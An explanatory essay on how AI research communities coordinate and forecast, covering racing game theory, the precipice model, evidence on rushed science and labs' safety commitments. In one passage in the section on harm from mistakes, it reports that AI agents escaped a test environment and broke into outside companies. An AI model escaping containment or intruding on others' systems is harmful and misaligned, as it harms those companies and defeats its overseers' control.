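# Coordination and foresight in AI research communities

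## How AI research is organised and what coordination and foresight mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is building and studying computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. Some of it is capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more. Other research aims to make them safe or to understand how they work. Thousands of researchers and a few dozen companies do this work. They compete for credit, money and customers, and no government, company or academy sets the pace for all of them or tells them all which problems to work on next.

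A research community coordinates when its members agree on something that none of them can bring about alone, such as a standard test, a limit on conference submissions or a slower pace of research. Foresight is a community's ability to predict what its research will make possible, and roughly when. Researchers have to foresee a danger before they can agree on how to respond to it, but even then they may carry on if each expects the others to do the same.

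### Who does the research

Universities write most AI papers, but companies build most of the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, attributes 68% of the AI papers of 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry, excluding papers with no known affiliation. Companies produced 87 of the 95 "notable" AI models of 2025, and universities produced one. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, for technical advance, historical importance or citations, so the list covers the top of the field rather than every model.

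*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the foundations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) first appeared in universities. Companies then lured academics away with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, but the top firms began to drop that promise after the release of ChatGPT, according to Albergotti (2024) in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*. High costs also shifted the work to companies. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while the typical academic in a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) could use about four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at a time.

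A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far.

Open-source developers publish models and software for others to download and alter. They overlap with universities and companies. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. These ranged from Llama, which Meta built largely in private before release, to the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations built the BLOOM model on a subsidised French supercomputer.

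### How results travel

Most results first appear as preprints, papers that their authors post online before anyone has reviewed them. The date on a preprint matters because of the priority rule, the custom that credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Counts in *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) imply that about 309,000 people posted computer science papers on arXiv, the main preprint site, in 2025, up from about 156,000 in 2021. More than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing there in 2025. About three-quarters of those who joined between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so most were not new to research. Still, turnover is very high, and any custom that depends on authors knowing and trusting one another has to work despite it.

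Conferences then have other researchers review each submission, and acceptance at a leading conference counts as a mark of quality. ICLR, one of the largest, accepted 5,355 of the 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 meeting, or 27.4% (ICLR, 2026). Submissions to NeurIPS, another of the largest, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025).

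A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, lets groups that have never met compare their systems, but this still takes some joint effort. EleutherAI, a group founded by volunteers, maintains a widely used program for running benchmarks. One of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that the core team keeps the final say over changes because thousands of users depend on the program.

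Other researchers can build on code and model weights more directly than on a paper alone. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further without paying for the original training. The website Hugging Face hosts almost two million models, though Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of them account for 99% of downloads. Researchers cannot tell from the weights alone how a model was trained. Stanford HAI found that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model without the data or the training software, teams at Hugging Face and at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, set out to reconstruct the missing parts and share them.

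People who publish their work can also benefit from what others do with it. The research institute Ai2 releases the text it uses to train its models. Outside researchers studying "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make a model fail in odd but repeatable ways, could trace some of the failures to fragments that rarely appeared in training. This hypothesis is much easier to check when the training text is open. An Ai2 developer said the finding led to work that improved the institute's own models.

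### What researchers get for it

In universities the "main currency is papers and citations", in the words of *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), an analysis of 17 million papers from 23 fields. It found that as the volume of papers rose, they became harder to read and made more inflated claims about their own importance. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) describes a loop that increases the number of papers in software engineering, a neighbouring field. Professors with more papers to assess have less time to judge quality, so they count papers instead. Employers then select applicants by the count, and applicants write more papers, even if no one involved thinks that counting is a good way to judge a scientist.

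Companies earn money from products and from being ahead of competitors. Publication used to help them do this by attracting talent, and OpenAI released the code and weights of its first language model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports two interpretations of the later secrecy. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever called open release unwise, while outside observers noted that the secrecy began when models became worth money.

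Open-source developers told Linåker and colleagues that their rewards included recognition among peers, jobs, a way into a market, open science for its own sake, and a model that works in Thai or Polish. An employee of SCB 10X, a Thai company, made the commercial case for openness, saying that if a firm keeps its model private, "no one will know how good your model is."

### Coordination failure in numbers

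A coordination failure occurs when each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Suppose two frontier labs each have a new model ready and can either test it for six months (restraint) or release it now (race). Each cell in the table shows the value of the outcome to Lab A, then to Lab B, in arbitrary units.

| | Lab B: restraint | Lab B: race |
|---|---|---|
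| Lab A: restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A: race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two AI labs both hold back from racing, they share the market and find the faults in their models before customers do. If only one races, it takes the customers. If both race, neither gains an advantage and both risk an accident.

Suppose labs A and B must each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. A gains one point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, since each lab gains by breaking the promise, but a penalty of more than one point for racing would.

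With the other payoffs unchanged, a lab racing alone might get 2 instead of 4 because customers distrust an untested product or because its leaders fear the accident more than they want the lead.

| | Lab B: restraint | Lab B: race |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A: restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A: race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. Each lab prefers restraint if the other shows it too (3 against 2), but prefers racing if the other races (1 against 0), so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If Lab A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better only when *p* is above one half. A lab that puts the chance at 40% will race, even though it would much rather both held back. Outside inspection or a believable public commitment can be enough to secure restraint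 without any penalty for racing, provided it creates common knowledge, meaning that each lab knows the other will hold back, knows that the other knows the same of it, and so on.

The remedy therefore depends on which game the labs are playing, and nobody can look up the real payoffs. Both tables assume that joint restraint is better for the labs than a joint race. Anyone who values fast progress more than the testing would put a larger number in the bottom right-hand cell, and if that number is above 3, there is no failure to correct. The tables also leave out everyone but the two labs, including the public, which may gain or lose more from a race than the labs do.

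Peer review is a smaller example with much more public evidence. Each extra submission gives its authors another chance of acceptance but adds to other people's reviewing work. *Position* (2026), a proposal to reward reviewers with credits, argues that the present system neither rewards good conduct nor deters bad conduct. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author among the reviewers, and ICLR 2027 allows each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review. A conference can impose this limit because it controls something that authors want. The limit may still not work very well. *Position* expects that under a harsh cap, prolific authors would remove their names from their lesser papers, which would still be submitted.

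Li and colleagues divided every paper equally among its authors and found that growth in the number of authors, rather than higher output per author, explains 98.9% of the growth in computer science preprints from 2022 to 2025. More authors can also mean more reviewers. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 did raise their output by 41%, but many newcomers with small shares in few papers cancelled this out in the average.

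### Three kinds of foresight, and how to score a forecast

The easiest forecasts to check are those of measured performance, such as the score the best model will reach on a given test by next December, because the result will be known on a set date. A forecaster can continue the past trend, which is called trend extrapolation, or use a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error as a function of its computing power, data or size. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into training data. For both reasons, a forecast of a score can be correct without being very informative.

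Forecasts of dates estimate when a given ability or event will arrive, and the estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour until 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap must come from doubts about adoption or from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability exists, when organisations use it, and when society changes as a result.

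A research community may forecast every item on a questionnaire well and still miss the most important development, because it may involve an ability that nobody has named yet. A questionnaire in 2015 could ask about translation scores, but it could hardly ask how well a language model would perform a new task from a plain-language description, because no model yet worked that way.

For forecasts that come with a probability and a clear outcome, calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on accuracy. Write 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Take three invented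 forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a certain exam by June | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A certain lab releases its next model's weights | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| An AI system wins a certain contest | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.54, so the score is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. If the forecaster had said 95% instead of 70% for the release of the weights, the score would have been about 0.32, worse than answering 50% every time, because squaring gives large errors much more weight.

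It takes at least dozens of forecasts to show whether someone is calibrated, because events given a 70% chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Even perfect calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated. Few forecasts of general human-level AI can be scored, since the field, as Sarma and colleagues put it, "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". We can only judge the forecasters by their record on nearer-term questions and hope that the skill carries over.

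### Where people disagree

People who think competition pushes research too fast believe the labs are stuck in something like one of the two games above. Their opponents dispute the payoffs, or point to what everybody else gains from faster progress.

A separate dispute is whether decentralised researchers choose good directions. Thousands of people following their own hunches may explore more directions than any plan could. An EleutherAI developer who had watched BigScience at work thought committees were a very inefficient way to reach consensus. But people who depend on citations or revenue may crowd into whatever work brings them soonest.

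Withholding research results may allow time to find harms, but it excludes outsiders who might have found them. It also protects profits, which makes the motive hard to judge from outside.

People disagree about whether progress in AI can be foreseen. Some trust the measured trends, while others expect the important abilities to be ones that nobody was measuring. If progress can be foreseen, whether researchers can act together on what they foresee depends a good deal on how many parties must agree. An agreement about how to train the most capable models might need the consent of only a handful of companies, at least at first, while an agreement about what to publish would have to bind hundreds of thousands of authors, many of whom will have stopped posting papers within four years.

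## The view that competition pushes research faster than its members want

Suppose several companies are building similar AI systems, and each would much rather finish first than second. Testing a system for dangerous behaviour uses staff, computing power and time that could have gone into finishing sooner. One company trims its testing a little and gets ahead, so its competitors trim theirs to catch up. The companies end up with the same chances of winning as before, but all of their systems are now more dangerous. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a race to the bottom and say it can go on until even the winner gains hardly anything.

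Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they still test their drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for much of the harm they cause. AI developers pay for less of the harm they cause. Customers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as a defendant whom a court's biased software rates as dangerous.

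By 2026 people inside the companies were describing their own position this way. In a petition, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs absurd, within days of OpenAI releasing a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. If Pachocki and the petitioners mean what they say, they are helping to set a pace they think is too fast.

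### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and the winner's level of safety determines the danger to everyone.

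Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe, working AI as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score, so it seldom changes the result when *µ* is 10 but nearly always matters when *µ* is close to zero.

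In one case of the model, there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose both teams start at *s* = 0.9 and Team A considers cutting its safety by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 on average and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance is worth about 0.009. But Team A would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its average payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than this reduction, so Team A makes the cut, and Team B reasons the same way. The gain from each further cut is 0.01 × *s*, which shrinks as *s* falls, while the reduction stays at 0.005.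 The two are equal at *s* = 0.5, where the teams stop. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

At the equilibrium, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team is as likely to win as it would have been if both had taken every precaution. Each team can expect a value of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under complete safety, when it would have a 50% chance of something worth 1.

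For *n* teams, the equilibrium level of safety is *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Halving the enmity in the example removes the danger, because a team that is fairly content to see its rival succeed gains less by beating it. With the original enmity, adding three teams raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. A team's own precautions matter only if it wins, and each of five teams wins one time in five, so the expected loss from cutting safety by 0.01 is 0.002 instead of 0.005. The gain from the cut is the same as with two teams, so all five keep cutting until *s* is 0.2.

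Knowing more can also raise the chance of disaster. The next table shows that chance, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak expects to lose, and it takes few precautions because they would benefit it only if it won. With two teams, for example, one with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2. Occasionally its rival is even weaker, so a team that took few precautions wins.

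When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger comes from close races. The most capable team always wins, but its precautions can't exceed its lead, or the second team could overtake it by taking fewer. A team that is 0.3 ahead can take precautions of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 can be completely safe.

These results have exceptions. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know each other's. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others.

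Nobody knows the values of *e* and *µ* for the AI industry, so the percentages are not estimates of any real danger. The model has a single finishing line and leaves out regulators, agreements and customers who might leave after a bad release. It also assumes that all safety work slows teams down, although Askell and colleagues point out that a safer system is usually worth more to customers. These assumptions may make the race look worse than it is. On the other hand, the model assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, unlike real developers.

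The point about information is harder to dismiss as an effect of simplified assumptions, because labs can see from public benchmark scores how close their rivals are, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has less room for caution. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

### What racing does to the quality of science

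Economists have found that they can tell hurried work from careful work in structural biology. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins by growing crystals of a protein, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the fitting can produce a better structure. The scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the data. Economists can therefore measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein, which is rarely possible in other fields.

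Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to study competition to publish first. They could see which proteins two teams had worked on at the same time, but not when scientists had feared a race. They therefore mainly compared proteins of high and low "potential", meaning the number of citations a paper on the protein was likely to receive. They predicted this from facts available before the work began, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. High-potential proteins should attract more teams, so scientists working on them should expect more rivals and work faster.

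Among 16,215 protein structures from ordinary university and company labs, about 10% of proteins with high potential (the 90th percentile) were in a priority race, against 6% of those with low potential (the 10th percentile). Labs took about two and a half months less (11%) to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure for the high-potential proteins. The quality of those structures was also lower by 0.7 standard deviations, which on a bell curve is a drop from the middle of the field to about the bottom quarter.

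The difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, which shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein allowed for each protein's size and complexity. They also compared projects by the same lead scientist, in case careless people choose fashionable proteins. The quality gap narrowed to about half a standard deviation, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

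The most useful comparison group is a set of publicly funded "structural genomics" consortia, whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups had much less reason to worry about being first. Only 19% of their 4,219 structures appeared in a paper, compared with 83% for the other labs. Quality fell less steeply with potential in the consortia than in the other labs. If difficulty explained the poor quality of promising structures, the decline should have been just as steep in both. The consortia also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while the other labs spent less time on them.

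Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment in which they randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers in several fields worked faster and made fewer quality checks when they believed competition was strong. Together with the evidence from the consortia, this makes a good case that competition causes some of the loss in quality.

Competition for credit seems to have made labs analyze structures faster but share them later. On average, the consortia deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other labs, partly because they often did not write a paper, while the other labs usually held back a structure until they had a manuscript ready.

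Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

The findings apply best to academic AI research, where authors also compete for priority and decide for themselves when a paper is good enough. Competition can lead researchers to cut corners even when the runner-up still gets much of the credit, as was the case for these biologists. In an earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

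Frontier labs compete for customers and investment as well as credit, which probably makes the pressure stronger. But they can see more of their rivals' progress than a structural biologist can, at least once a model is public. A similar study of AI labs would be very hard to do because nobody has a measure of AI safety as objective as the archive's measures of a protein structure. The effect on speed in biology was modest and covers only part of each project, so it offers little support for the idea that competition makes a field move several times faster.

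The biggest difference is in how much harm a mistake can do. Another team can redo a poor protein structure, and a lab can correct a faulty AI model if the damage is small. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered the economic damage minimal but argued that a more capable group of agents behaving just as badly could have done catastrophic harm (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If he is right, a pace of research whose mistakes biologists could fix afterwards might be too fast for AI.

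### When competitors can hold back together

Askell and colleagues accept that competition can create a trap, but they ask what would let companies out of it. They start from a general version of the two-lab games described earlier. Let *a* be a lab's payoff if both hold back, *b* if it holds back alone, *c* if it races alone and *d* if both race. If it thinks the other lab will hold back with probability *p*, it should hold back when

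*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The inequality gives five conditions that favour cooperation. One is more trust, meaning a higher *p*, and the other four are changes in the payoffs. In the assurance game above, *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, so a lab would hold back only if it thought the other lab more likely than not to do the same. Each of the payoff changes below, made on its own, lowers that threshold from one half to one third.

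| Condition | In plain terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more | *a* rises from 3 to 4 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 0.5 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | *c* falls from 2 to 1 |
| Shared downside | A joint race is worse | *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 |

The lab in the earlier example, which raced because it thought its rival had only a 40% chance of holding back, would itself hold back after any one of these changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust can't help until the payoffs change. Liability for accidents, fines, and customers who avoid unsafe products can all change them. Repeated dealings can too, because a company that breaks an agreement can expect its competitors to retaliate later. Very fast progress makes the threat of retaliation less effective, since one round of the race might decide the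 outcome.

Close competition makes cooperation harder, because the reward for breaking an agreement is greatest when two companies are nearly level. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, reaches much the same conclusion by considering how far ahead the leader is. However, Askell and colleagues want companies to be more open so that they can trust each other, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* knowing rivals' capability usually increases the risk. The two positions can be reconciled if labs show each other what precautions they take without revealing how close they are to the next breakthrough.

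The American nuclear and chemical industries have both tried to regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear industry's inspection body is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's safety programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. This supports OpenAI's position in June 2026, when it argued that governments and not "private companies acting alone" must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic said in the same week that it would work with others on ways to make a slowdown or pause credible.

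The labs' conduct since then fits the trap only in part. OpenAI paused some of its frontier development after its agents broke into other companies, which shows that a leading lab can pause without waiting for others, at least after a frightening accident. The pause did not last, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September.

In September, Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who check a lab's practices. Amodei's plan left limits on the rate of progress to a second step, which needs coordination across the industry and, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, help from government. A lab in an assurance game would take the step that requires little sacrifice at once and make the harder one depend on others, but so would a lab in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted to look responsible. Telling the two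 apart would require seeing what a lab does when it is confident that its rivals will hold back, and no frontier lab has yet had that confidence.

The labs' attitude to binding rules is more revealing, because a lab caught in either game should welcome a rule that restrains every lab. OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several American states, according to Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, which raised more than $100 million, to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda".

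A company that felt trapped in the race would have a strong reason to support some binding rule, and political spending of this kind is easier to explain if some of the people in charge prefer the race to joint restraint. A company may still have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, since a rule in one state may not bind its competitors elsewhere, and a badly designed audit could cost a lot and protect nobody. The labs may also differ in what they prefer. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit the speed of progress.

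### Whether talk of a race creates one

If the labs are in an assurance game, a false belief that everyone is racing can start a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warned that both a race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and looked for other descriptions that would favour collaboration.

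Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does not depend on the precipice model, but the model makes it more precise. Race talk can raise enmity by presenting a rival's victory as a catastrophe. In the two-team example, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increased the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Race talk can also make rivals seem closer than they are. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.8 ahead but thinks the lead is 0.3 will take precautions of 0.3 instead of 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 70%.

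Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors have since traced how American companies use the idea of a race with China, work that one of them summarised in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI's submission on the American government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every policy it wanted to the rivalry. Yet China's main AI strategy does not mention general intelligence, and the Chinese government has not concentrated computing power as a serious national attempt would require. Contributors to a set of Cambridge essays similarly warn that talk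 of a race can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

This is good evidence that companies have exaggerated the race for their own benefit, but weaker evidence that the exaggeration caused it. Transformer also reports that the heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build general intelligence. By July 2026, Chinese models with downloadable weights were closing the gap with American ones. Competitors can threaten a lab's business whatever their government's official strategy is.

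Even without China, American labs would have each other to race against. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, complained about a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs' public language changed a good deal during 2026, with Altman saying that pacing development was "in everyone's interest", but they kept releasing stronger models. So far the better language has changed what governments hear from the labs more than how the labs behave, though a few months is too short to show that it has no effect. Even governments have been hard to persuade. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in September on the grounds that China would not pause.

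### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and its competitors copy it to avoid losing out. The clearest example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic has published them.

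Good behaviour brings a company staff and sales, so in the games it loses less by holding back alone and gains less by racing alone. Both changes favour restraint without requiring an agreement. But outsiders can reward only what they can see. A job candidate can find out whether a lab publishes risk reports or lets in outside evaluators, but would find it much harder to learn how thoroughly the lab tested a model it uses only internally, or whether it delayed a training run for testing.

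The evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's own account, and he has a stake in the idea that Anthropic improves the industry by competing in it. The essay calls the practice in the recruitment story only "X", so outsiders cannot check how often rivals followed. Embedded evaluators are a better test because the dates are public. Anthropic promised them in September 2026 and had started working with them by November. By then, a White House accord was recommending similar steps for the whole industry. The idea spread quickly, but a government recommendation is a different mechanism from losing recruits to a competitor, and other labs still have to act on it.

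Staff did put pressure on AI labs in 2026. Coxon resigned publicly, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported the criticism but said the company was trying its best. However, Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A researcher who thinks every leading lab is going too fast has no better employer to move to, and leaving the field does not reward any lab for being slower.

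Amodei also admits that a company has most influence over its rivals when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". To keep its influence, it has to keep releasing models good enough to attract the best staff and the most customers, which pushes everyone else to go faster. A race to the top may therefore work quite well for evaluators, published safety research and other things a company can do without losing its lead. It is least suited to slowing down, which is why Amodei, after six years of arguing that competition could make AI safer, now wants a law to limit the pace.

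## The view that uncoordinated research finds good directions by itself

Competition can make researchers hurry and still lead them to the right problems. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a classic argument that scientists choose their directions best when nobody plans for them. He compared them to helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few will fit together. If they all work on one puzzle in sight of each other, everyone can see what each new piece makes possible, and whoever is best placed takes the next step. A supervisor who assigned every step would limit the group to what one person could notice.

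Scientists follow the progress of the puzzle by reading each other's results. Polanyi compared this "mutual adjustment" to a market, where buyers and sellers respond to prices without anyone directing them. He thought scientists could also judge merit without a central authority. Nobody understands all of science, but each scientist can judge the neighbouring specialities, whose members can judge the ones next to theirs, and so on across every field. Scientists favoured by the resulting shared opinion get posts, grants and space in journals. Polanyi admitted that this system sometimes suppresses good unorthodox work for a time, but he accepted that in order to keep out cranks.

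Planning research is also hard because discoveries have uses nobody expects. On a BBC programme in January 1945, Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked about possible technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, though Einstein had published the theory forty years earlier and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

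Later that year the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, tried a mild form of planning. Its committees listed neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. The chemistry committee wanted a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, who was professor of physical chemistry there. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. It is weak proof, because the Society could only make recommendations, which universities were free to ignore. The bomb came out of a directed government programme, though Polanyi allowed for emergencies in which scientists willingly take on public tasks.

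AI research only partly meets Polanyi's conditions. Academics publish their results openly, but the top companies now publish less, so other researchers can no longer see some of their work. Polanyi also excluded industrial laboratories from his argument, and companies now build most of the leading AI models.

### Ten researchers and two methods

Scientists often have to choose between rival methods of uncertain value, and they may all choose the same one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so each of them reasonably uses X-rays. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

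Real sciences have sometimes avoided this because a few people were stubborn. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists thought they had shown that no force could move the continents. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thought geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was being unreasonable. Kitcher then asked whether a less noble motive, the wish to win a prize, might spread scientists across different approaches more reliably.

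Suppose ten researchers must each choose Method A or Method B, and at most one of the two can work. With unlimited effort, A would have a 60% chance of success and B a 30% chance. Each person who joins a method closes 30% of the gap between its current chance and its maximum. With *n* people, A's chance of success is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) and B's is 0.3 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ). The numbers are invented, but Kitcher used a curve of this shape.

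| How people choose | On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the better method | 10 | 0 | 58.3% | 0% | 58.3% |
| Everyone seeks a share of the credit | 8 | 2 | 56.5% | 15.3% | 71.8% |
| A planner picks the best division | 6 | 4 | 52.9% | 22.8% | 75.7% |

The planner compares the marginal gain of each method, which is how much one more person would add. With six people on A and four on B, the last person to join each method added about 3 percentage points, and one more would add only about 2 to either. Moving anyone from one method to the other would therefore lose more than it gained.

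Now suppose the researchers care only about a prize for solving the problem, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. They compare average gains, which are a method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. With all ten on A, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize. The first to move to B would have a 9% chance, so somebody moves. A second person follows, because two people on B have 7.7% each, compared with 6.4% each for nine on A. Nobody else moves, because a third person on B would have 6.6%, less than the 7.1% that each of the eight on A already has.

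By competing for the prize, researchers move the group more than three-quarters of the way from the worst division in the table to the best. They go no further because part of a newcomer's chance of winning is taken from colleagues' chances. The eighth person on A has a 7.1% chance of winning but adds only 1.5 percentage points to the chance that anyone solves the problem. The same person would add 4.4 points on B.

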